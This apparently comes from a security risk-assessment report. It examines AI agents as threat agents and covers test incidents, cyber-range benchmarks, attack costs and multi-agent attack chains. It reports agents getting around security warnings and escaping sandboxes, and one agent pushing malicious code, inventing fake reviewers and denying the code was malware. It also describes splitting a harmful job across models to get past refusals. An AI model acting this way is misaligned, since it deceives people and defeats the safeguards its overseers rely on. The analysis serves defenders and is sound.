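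The other two scenarios include a malicious user. In one, the user asks a backup agent to download a file that is really malware. In the other, the user demands a public post containing a password and falsely claims that management has approved it. The agents mostly refused once they met a security warning, but in some runs they bypassed the protection, although the user had not told them to. These cases mix two of the roles, because the user chose the harm and the agents chose to defeat a safeguard while carrying it out.

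Irregular gives no exact rates, so the experiments show that agents can behave like this but not how often they do. It names four conditions that seemed to contribute:

- The agent can use general tools, such as a command line, without restriction.
- Its instructions stress urgency, initiative or the need to succeed.
- It meets an obstacle or a cue that points towards security, such as an "access denied" message.
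- Two agents keep pushing each other to find another way.

Irregular maintains that such tools and instructions are standard practice, but some of its wording is hard to call neutral. It told one agent to be "ruthless" with another, so the result is hardly surprising. Irregular also cites two cases from outside its laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server was asked to authenticate, and it found and used another way to gain full control of the machine. In the other case, a model collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

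The weakest part of the argument is its claim about foresight, and the second step doesn't need it. Anyone who runs an AI agent can now foresee that it may look for a way around a refusal, even if they can't foresee which way. It would be strange if the agent stopped being a threat agent once people expected this, since predictable burglars are still a threat. The second step needs only the condition that nobody ordered the act. That condition holds for the research system, the coding agent and the real companies in Anthropic's incidents, but not for the practice targets.

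### How far bad tests explain the incidents

Many security professionals blamed the testers for failing to contain the models. McKerchar (2026), of the security company Sophos, described the Hugging Face break-in as more about containment than about the attacker, and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's incidents. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, outside experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. One of them, Ram Varadarajan of the security firm Acalvio, argued that when safety testing depends entirely on the environment containing the model, the vulnerability is the environment rather than the model. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes that none of its incidents would have occurred in environments that were properly cut off from the internet.

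A vulnerability does no harm until a threat agent uses it, so we still need to understand the model's behavior after finding one in a sandbox. A sandbox has to withstand the model it contains, so its builders need to know how that model behaves when it gets stuck. Critics who ask for better containment have more or less accepted this.

The test environment may not fully explain how an AI agent behaves, since different models seem to act differently in the same environment. Some evidence for this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving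 a test system. They eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It found a public open-source project that it apparently took to be connected with the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then created false identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found no problems (AISI technical paper, quoted in Willison, 2026). A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI is also unsure how far the agent distinguished real people from parts of a fictional exercise.

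AISI's figures imply that at least one unsanctioned action occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of the 35 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs with the five other models. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters, but all seven models had the same open internet, so it does not by itself explain the difference between them. This was not a controlled comparison. Faulty prompts made the task look impossible to solve within the rules in some runs, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Faulty prompts don't explain every case, because some agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

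In follow-up experiments, Anthropic compared models more systematically in simulated environments. One test was a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. The other consisted of ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Runs with an attempt to get out of the sandbox |
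|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With the scenarios held roughly constant, the rates range from 12 to 82 percent in one test and from 0 to 70 percent in the other. A bad test can't account for differences that large. The rates in the two tests do not track each other closely, so an assessor could not sum up a model's bad behaviour in a single score. The figures for one version are also a poor guide to the next. The sandbox results suggest that the behaviour also occurs outside exercises about hacking.

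The absolute rates deserve less trust because another AI system ran the tests and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushed the figures up. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after they had described the environment in their reasoning as a simulation, which it was. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about why later models behaved better. Training may have improved, or those models may recognise tests more often. If the second explanation is right, test results are a less reliable guide to what an agent will do on a real network, such as a hospital's.

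The critics are right to doubt that the incidents generalise widely. Most organisations do not order their agents to attack anything, and public versions of the models come with filters. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incidents support listing an AI agent as a threat agent, but they help an assessor very little in estimating how likely it is to cause harm.

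### Neither an adversary nor an accident

An assessor who lists the agent will find that neither NIST's adversarial class nor its accidental class fits it well. The harm resembles an accident in that nobody wanted it and it came about during assigned work. But a technician who accidentally wipes the wrong disk doesn't look for another way to wipe it, whereas these agents persisted. Mythos 5 tried one email provider after another, and the agent in AISI's test answered an objection by inventing a reviewer.

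The rating scales also fit these agents poorly. For accidents, NIST rates only how far the effects reach, so an assessor can't record that the agent has expert skill or that it tries a second route when the first one closes. The adversarial scales do cover skill, but the lowest level of the intent scale is already a wish to disrupt, deface or misuse systems, and the hospital's troubleshooting agent is only meant to speed up a server. NIST's structural class doesn't fit either, because it covers software that stops doing its job, and these agents were working effectively.

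Intel's reckless employee is a closer match, and Anthropic also uses the word "recklessness". But a warning's effect can fade faster in a model than in an employee, who will usually remember the next day that a system is off limits. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40 percent of the time if three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

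An assessor who has to use NIST's method could avoid judging an AI agent's intent by basing the method's two likelihood judgements on different evidence. The assessor could use records of past runs to estimate how likely the agent is to start something harmful, as for accidents, and use the agent's skill and the reach of its credentials to estimate how likely harm is to follow, as for an adversary.

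### IST's grading of the incidents

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, rates such events on a scale that measures loss of control over AI systems, not damage. The scale runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published in early August, places the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's findings at Level 2. Incidents reach that level when they move from a test environment into production systems and when several observations point to the same warning sign. In these cases, the shared sign was that the AI systems acquired resources without authorisation. IST finds the AISI case the most concerning because it also involved deception and manipulation.

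Both grounds for the grade are questionable. All the agents were being tested, and only the effects of their actions reached production systems, which differs from a product misbehaving at a customer's office. The three sets of break-ins were also bound to share the sign of acquiring a resource without authorisation, because any AI system that breaks into somebody else's computer does that. IST also lists scheming among the overall behaviours, although its case-by-case analysis finds none in any of the three. Anthropic's later, more detailed study found no attempts to evade oversight in its own incidents. It called them serious, but saw them as a more severe form of faults Anthropic already knew about rather than a new kind.

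IST's account of what the incidents had in common is more useful to defenders than the grade. In every case, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A hospital meets two of these three conditions if it gives its troubleshooting agent an internet connection and doesn't monitor it in real time.

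## What AI agents bring as attackers in skill, cost, speed and stealth

By late 2026, the best AI agents could take over a well-built test network without human help, at a median cost of $168. They work fast and do not tire, but they generate a lot of activity that could reveal them, and the main tests did not include a security team trying to stop them. Figures for skill and cost come from laboratory measurements, while most evidence on speed and stealth comes from defenders' reports and from counts of real attacks, which can rise for reasons other than AI.

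### Skill in simulated company networks

Capture-the-flag exercises test separate skills, but a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI built an attack route into the network and scores each run by the number of steps the model completes.

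In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version finished 6 of 10 runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and 3 of 10 on a second range that imitates an industrial control system. Each of the original runs was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so the score depends partly on how much the tester will spend.

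AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network follows many standard defensive practices. AISI planted no route this time, so a model had to find one that the designers had missed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models:

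| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model may not always succeed, since one with a true success rate of 78 percent would still manage twelve successes in a row about one time in 20. Even so, this is a large advance on April, when the best model usually failed on a much easier network. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is closer to what a security researcher does than to running ready-made attack software.

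The test conditions favoured the models. AISI again switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the results apply to an operator with an unrestricted model. No security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials or internet connection, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about lateral movement than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

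OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy result evidence for the second condition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but never successfully attacked a fully hardened one.

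The two findings may just reflect different definitions of "hardened". A network with a setup error and nobody defending it could well be easier than Irregular's toughest targets. There is no common scale for comparing their difficulty, and Thesis9 notes that AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

Many break-ins need far less skill. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that in most of the summer's break-ins during tests, which also involved models from Google and Meta, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

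### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Attacking software takes skill at finding flaws and at writing exploits, the code or input that makes use of them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found clear progress in writing exploits and less certain progress in finding flaws.

Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks.

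Epoch had no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations recorded. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. It is unclear from the counts how much of the rise came from more searching and how much from models getting better at finding flaws.

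The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because there may have been little left to find, but the result fits Epoch's view that AI models were already good at finding flaws.

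Better exploit writing also helps with the search for flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and people waste less time on false alarms. The main worry for defenders, though, is the n-day, a flaw that is already publicly known. The attacker only has to write the exploit, which is the task at which Mythos Preview improved most. A hospital that installs a fix a month late is therefore more exposed to improvements in exploit writing than one that installs it at once.

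### What an attack costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost about $11 an hour, compared with about $10 for GPT-6 Astra, but the newer model cost less overall because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A fair comparison for that time would be how long skilled people need to break into the same network. Some news coverage instead compared it with the five months AISI spent building the range, and Thesis9 objects that this compares passing a test with building one.

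These costs cover only the use of the model. A criminal also has to find a target, gain a foothold and turn stolen data into money, using a model whose safeguards don't block the attack. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the falling cost of real attacks largely to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models are probably less capable than the one AISI tested, so the $168 figure does not directly apply to them.

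Low costs change which victims are worth attacking. An attack pays, leaving punishment aside, if

*probability of success × gain > cost*

Suppose a small clinic would pay a ransom of $10,000, and an attack by a human team would cost $20,000. The team would lose money even if it always succeeded. An agent that costs $168 per attempt would break even at a success rate of 1.7 percent. The ransom and the team's price are invented, but real clinics have been protected by being too small to be worth attacking, and that protection weakens as attacks get cheaper.

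### Speed and the counts of exploited flaws

An agent's speed matters most between when a weakness is discovered and when it is fixed. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers' software searches exhaustively and adjusts immediately after a failure, but according to the NCSC it exploits no new kinds of weakness.

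Google counted an average of 8 zero-days exploited by attackers per month in 2025. Earlier in 2026 the average was 11, and in August 2026 the count was 22. If cases turned up independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 440 months. The cases are not fully independent, because one group may use several flaws and one investigation may uncover them all. The August count is still hard to dismiss as chance, but one month is not enough to establish a trend.

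The cause is much less clear, because the count alone is consistent with several explanations. Attackers may have used AI to find more zero-days. Defenders may have used it to notice more attacks, which would raise the count even if attackers did nothing new. Attackers with unused zero-days may also have hurried to use them before AI-assisted repairs made them useless.

A count of zero-days also misses much of what AI agents seem to be doing. It leaves out n-days, exposed keys and weak passwords, so the attacks that the NCSC describes would hardly change the total. And because it counts flaws rather than victims, a zero-day used against 10,000 companies adds no more than one used against a single embassy.

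Repairs have increased much more visibly than attacks. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in the autumn of 2026, yet experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). That was three weeks before the NCSC reported its marked rise. Both statements can be true if attacks that use AI are growing from a small base or replacing manual ones.

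On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites installed the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Many exploits followed, but most did not work. By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

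Language models can produce plausible exploit code in bulk, which may explain the flood of exploits, although people published broken ones long before AI. The number of exploits is a poor measure of danger. A defender needs to know how soon the first working one appeared and how many sites were still unpatched at that point. The lack of mass attacks is mildly reassuring, but it does not prove that AI did not help attackers. Emergency precautions may have prevented such attacks, and anyone with a working exploit had good reason to keep it secret.

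### Stealth against a defended network

The NCSC finds the current attack software noisy and easy to detect. This is partly because agents work by trial and error, and each attempt can leave a record, such as a failed login or a request to a machine the account has never used before. An agent that searches exhaustively makes far more of these attempts than an experienced intruder, who can rule out many of them in advance.

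The longer an attack chain is, the more likely it is to set off an alarm. Suppose each of 32 steps has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance of finishing without an alarm is 0.95³², or about 19 percent. For a clumsier intruder with a 20 percent chance of an alarm at each step, it is less than one in a thousand.

This weakness in stealth may not last, and the NCSC warns that later attack software could be designed with more emphasis on it. In Irregular's tests, however, the average score on evasion tasks rose only from 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 percent.

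A fast attack can succeed despite setting off alarms if nobody acts on them in time. At the median pace from Zero Energy, an attack that starts at six on a Friday evening is over before half past nine on Saturday morning. A hospital whose security staff work only on weekdays would not see the alarms until Monday. Someone on duty who could disconnect the affected machine within an hour would have stopped even the fastest of AISI's runs before it finished. Defenders still need people for this job because, in the view of the NCSC's David Chismon, autonomous AI defences are not mature enough to rely on.

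Neither of AISI's ranges can show how such a contest would end. On The Last Ones, models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so stealth brought no advantage. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team was watching and responding. Real defenders change the network during an attack, by resetting passwords or cutting connections, so solving a static network does not show that a model can cope with these changes. The test also did not measure whether a model could keep its access for weeks or do serious damage.

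Other differences could help either side. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. Employees can fall for a trick or report that something looks odd. AISI's description of its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" is reasonable for what the models can do under these conditions, but they might succeed less often against a network with people defending it.

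### Persistence and deterrence

A human attacker may get tired or bored and give up, but an agent's operator can start another run. This makes an unreliable agent much more dangerous than its success rate suggests. If each run has a 30 percent chance of success, as in Mythos Preview's first runs on The Last Ones, ten independent runs have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation only works if the failures are partly due to luck. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, and repeating a run will not help a model that lacks a skill the attack requires. Defenders may also learn from the first failed attempt and close the weakness that the next nine would have used.

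The threat of prison may deter an AI agent's operator, but it does not deter the agent. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An assessor should therefore still rate the operator's motive and fear of punishment, but use the agent's ratings for skill and persistence. A deterrent has to persuade the operator not to start the run, or to stop it once it has started.

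AI agents weaken deterrents that rely on effort, because the operator no longer has to spend weeks on a difficult target. Their effect on the fear of punishment is less clear. An operator who leaves the work to agents may feel safer, but running many noisy attacks also creates more chances to get caught. If each attack had an independent 1 percent chance of leading the police to the operator, the chance over 100 attacks would be about 63 percent. This risk matters little to operators whom the police cannot reach, such as a state agency working from its own territory.

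When the operator did not intend an attack, as in Anthropic's incidents, there is no criminal plan to deter. A clear prohibition may still stop the agent, as the operator's note did with Opus 4.7. Legal liability could also make the operator more careful about which credentials they give the agent and how long they let it run unsupervised.

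## How a multi-agent attack chain differs from a single intrusion

When an operator reruns a failed agent, the new run usually starts the attack from the beginning. When agents work together, one can continue from the point another has reached. This weakens the old security argument that a defender can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of its steps.

### The kill chain

The argument is best known from the kill chain, a model of intrusion that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the American defence company Lockheed Martin, set out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They borrowed the name from military targeting and divided an intrusion into seven phases. The extortion gang's attack on the hospital might go through them like this:

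1. Reconnaissance: the gang finds the receptionist's email address.
2. Weaponisation: it prepares a document that carries malicious code.
3. Delivery: it emails her the document.
4. Exploitation: she opens it, and the code runs.
5. Installation: the code installs a program that lets the gang come back.
6. Command and control: the program connects to the gang's server, and a person takes over.
7. Actions on objectives: the gang moves on to the records server and scrambles the records.

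Each phase depends on the one before, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". For example, if a filter deletes the attacker's email, the later phases don't happen.

Hutchins and colleagues expected a determined intruder to come back and to reuse tools and servers to keep attacks affordable. Defenders may recognise whatever the intruder reuses. In one example, defenders block a malicious email in December and find a zero-day exploit inside it. In March the intruder changes the email enough to get past the earlier defences but reuses the exploit, which the defenders now know about.

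The model is based on a human intruder who works by hand and needs a lot of effort to change everything between attempts. AI agents may need less, since both Astra models built or repaired their own tools in AISI's tests. Breaking one link still stops an attack along any single route into the hospital, but several agents can follow several routes at once. Deleting the email doesn't stop an agent that has found an exposed password. To stop both routes, the hospital has to block a step they share, such as the connection to the records server.

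### Three forms of multi-agent chain

AI agents form a multi-agent attack chain only if they pass tasks, findings or instructions to one another. Ten agents that attack the hospital without communicating carry out ten single intrusions, even if the same gang started all of them. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, reports that security agents generally cooperate through messages, shared memory or delegation down a hierarchy.

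The chains take three forms, depending on who divides up the work:

- In a directed team, a coordinator gives the other agents their tasks and collects the results. Human attackers have run campaigns with teams of this kind.
- In a self-organising population, no agent is in charge. The agents read and add to shared notes, and each picks its own next step, much as the agents did that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests.
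- In a chain through other people's agents, the attacker gets the victims' own AI agents to carry out steps, for instance by prompt injection. The attacker may not run any agents at all.

The form of a chain affects where defenders can break it. A directed team stops if it loses its coordinator, unless another agent can take over. A self-organising population can survive losing any one member, but it depends on its shared notes. When a chain runs through the victims' agents, the victims can restrict what those agents may do. However, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Thinker to Society* that harmful instructions can spread from agent to agent, and that fixing a single agent cannot solve this.

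### What several agents change

Dividing an attack among several agents helps because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A long attack produces a lot of text, from scan results to error messages, and an agent that only handles passwords can ignore most of it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source systems for automated penetration testing and found that on hard tasks, single agents used more tokens per call to the model than most teams of agents did.

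Several agents can also work in parallel. One can try the exposed password while another tests the database flaw, which makes the attack faster even if the total work is the same.

Findings can spread quickly between agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small teams a forum where any agent could post notes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

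Shared notes make individual agents replaceable as well. If the hospital disconnects the machine that one agent is using, another can read its notes and continue from elsewhere. This works only while the access described in the notes still exists. Resetting a stolen password locks out every agent that relied on it, so removing access is more effective than disconnecting agents one at a time.

### Splitting a harmful job into harmless steps

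AI companies train their models to refuse malicious requests, but a model can only refuse what it recognises as malicious. A coordinator could give each agent a step that an honest administrator might also ask for, such as listing the software on a server, so the harm may be visible only to someone who sees all the steps.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested a simple version of this with two models. Each of the 300 tasks called for a working program with a particular security flaw. A capable model with strict refusals first wrote a secure program, which is a harmless task, and a weaker but more permissive model then added the flaw.

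Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded on 43 percent of the tasks. Alone, Opus succeeded on none and Llama on 2 percent. Llama succeeded on only about 3 percent when it did both halves of each task itself, so the gain came from combining the models and not merely from splitting the task. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, a weak model that was already fairly good at the tasks, which succeeded on 24 percent alone and 50 percent with Opus.

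These models are long out of date, and GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the results. The models also only wrote code and didn't break into anything. But the reason the experiment worked still applies: Opus did nothing it should have refused, and a developer who tests only its own model would find nothing wrong. Splitting the job does less to hide an attack from the victim, because the hospital can still see strange logins and scrambled records.

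### Why sharing changes the odds

Suppose an attack has five stages, and an agent has a 0.3 chance of success at each. An agent that gets one try per stage completes all five with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. For ten agents that don't share anything, the chance that at least one gets through is

*1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 percent*

Now suppose that whenever one agent passes a stage, all ten can start on the next. The team is stuck only if all ten fail at the same stage, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent. The chance of completing all five stages is

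*(1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 87 percent*

It would take about 830 separate agents to match that.

The comparison puts the separate agents at a disadvantage because each one stops at its first failure. A single agent that keeps its progress and gets ten tries at every stage also reaches 87 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes from keeping progress after a failure, and the other nine agents add speed.

Both formulas assume that every try is independent and equally likely to succeed. The table shows how the results change if defenders make one stage harder, or if some stages are impossible for the model.

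| Chance of success at each stage | Ten agents, no sharing | Ten agents, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% at all five | 2.4% | 87% |
| 30% at four, 3% at the fifth | 0.24% | 23% |
| Each stage equally likely to be impossible for every agent or to give each try a 60% chance | 1.7% | 3.1% |

Making one stage ten times harder cuts the separate agents' chance of success by a factor of ten, but the team's by a factor of less than four. A defence that makes a stage harder without blocking it is therefore much less effective against a team. Lockheed Martin's rule still holds if the defence blocks a stage completely, because both chances then fall to zero.

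In the last row, the average chance of success per stage is still 30 percent, but sharing loses nearly all of its advantage. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so what stops one agent may well stop all ten. The first row is therefore closer to a best case for the attacker than to a forecast.

Sharing also depends on agents being able to tell when they have succeeded. In the capture-the-flag tests by Peng and colleagues, 8 of the 13 systems reported a made-up flag at least once. A team that believes such a report may waste every agent's run, whereas an agent working alone wastes only its own.

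### The cost in noise

If all ten agents in a team try all five stages, they make 50 attempts. If defenders have a 2 percent chance of noticing each attempt, the probability that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Ten separate agents that each stop at their first failure make only about 14 attempts in total, and defenders have about a 25 percent chance of noticing at least one. The team has about a 32 percent chance of getting through all five stages unnoticed, compared with 87 percent if nobody is watching. If its agents took turns, they would need only about 16 attempts on average, but they would be slower than agents working in parallel.

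Here too, the attempts are probably not independent. Fifty similar attempts might all trigger the same alarm or all avoid it. If defenders trace one agent to a server that the others also use, they may find all the agents at once.

### A test with stages

The experiment closest to this arithmetic, reported in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), used puzzle games instead of computer networks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents played 25 games with six to ten levels each. They had to work out the rules for themselves, and what they learned on one level helped with the next.

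Teams of five agents that shared their findings finished 8.0 percent of their games, while the best of five separate agents finished 2.2 percent. It took 33 separate agents to match the team. Teams got within five levels of the end 1.2 times as often as the five separate agents and finished 3.6 times as often. One would expect the lead to grow this way if each shared success carries forward. However, the gains were concentrated, since teams of five finished only four of the games at all.

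On a set of command-line tasks where agents couldn't reliably measure their progress, two agents that shared information did no better than two that worked separately. In an intrusion, agents can probably measure their progress reliably only some of the time. An agent knows at once whether a password works, but it may not be able to tell whether an odd reply from a server points to a flaw.

### Teams and single agents on security tasks

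In an early comparison, a team of AI agents outperformed a lone agent. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), combined a planner, a manager and specialists in particular kinds of flaw, and tested the team on 14 real vulnerabilities. "Zero-day" here means that the agents didn't know about the vulnerabilities, although the vendors did. The team exploited 42 percent of them within five tries, and its success rate on a single try was 4.3 times that of a lone agent.

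*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports an even larger gap between multi-agent and single-agent systems. Incalmo, a system with a planner and specialist agents, succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated company networks, while the strongest single agent succeeded on 3. But Incalmo also keeps a running record of the machines it has found, which may matter as much as the number of agents because it keeps the system from losing track of its progress.

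More controlled tests have produced mixed results. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) tested five arrangements of agents on 20 small programs, each with one flaw. They ran each arrangement with three models, with and without access to the source code, for 600 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if an automatic check confirmed that the agents had found and exploited the right flaw.

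| Arrangement | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three separate agents, best result counts | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote on what to try | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| A coordinator with specialists | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| A coordinator's choice plus one alternative | 51.7% | $0.155 |

In the best arrangement, three agents worked without communicating, so it was not a multi-agent chain. It succeeded 64 percent of the time. If the single agent's failures had been due only to chance, three agents would have succeeded about 88 percent of the time. The attempts were far from independent because some targets were too hard for all three agents.

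The coordinator did badly because its team tested only the first flaw on the list of suspected flaws it drew up, while the single agent worked its way down the list. A coordinator that let its team test more of the suspected flaws might have done better.

Still, poor communication is a common problem in teams. In one system that Peng and colleagues examined, the agent that carried out tasks reported so little about its failures that the planner kept assigning nearly the same task. Three of the top six systems, out of 13, used a single agent. The winner was a team, but after initial reconnaissance its agents worked mostly in parallel and rarely communicated. The runner-up, also a team, kept its tasks and findings in a structured record that all its agents could read and change. General-purpose coding agents with only simple instructions beat most of the specialised systems.

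In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a lone GPT-5 agent and a GPT-5 team with a planner and an evaluator each solved 19 of 30 web-hacking exercises at least once in three runs. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent that rarely created helper agents, also solved 19, with one run per exercise. The team was more consistent, solving 16 exercises in all three runs against the lone agent's 12. It also cost less on average, at $0.59 per exercise against $0.90, but took almost three times as long. Changing the model made a bigger difference than adding agents, since a lone agent on the older GPT-4.1 solved only 9.

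### When a team is worth its cost

Teams use more computing power in most of these comparisons, and some of their advantage comes from using it faster. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single agent both tried to make a program run faster. They were about level after spending $200 each. The single agent took the full 20 hours to spend that much, while the team spent $509 in the same time and pulled ahead. An attacker who expects the hospital to install a fix tomorrow may be willing to pay more to finish in time.

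Larger teams of agents don't always perform better. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks, most of them unrelated to security. On a browser-exploit task scored from 0 to 16, a lone agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40, still far below the maximum. On the four tasks where they also tried a single team of 100, ten separate teams of ten did better by 8 to 30 percent. Agents copy each other's best ideas, and in a large team this leaves too few of them exploring alternatives. Adding a manager made teams of ten worse on all three tasks for which they reported results, none of which involved security.

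Working in a team helps less when each agent uses a stronger model. An agent with a 95 percent chance of passing each of five stages completes all five at the first attempt 77 percent of the time. With two such agents, even if they share nothing, the chance that at least one completes all five is about 95 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest range in every completed run, would probably gain little there from working in a team except speed.

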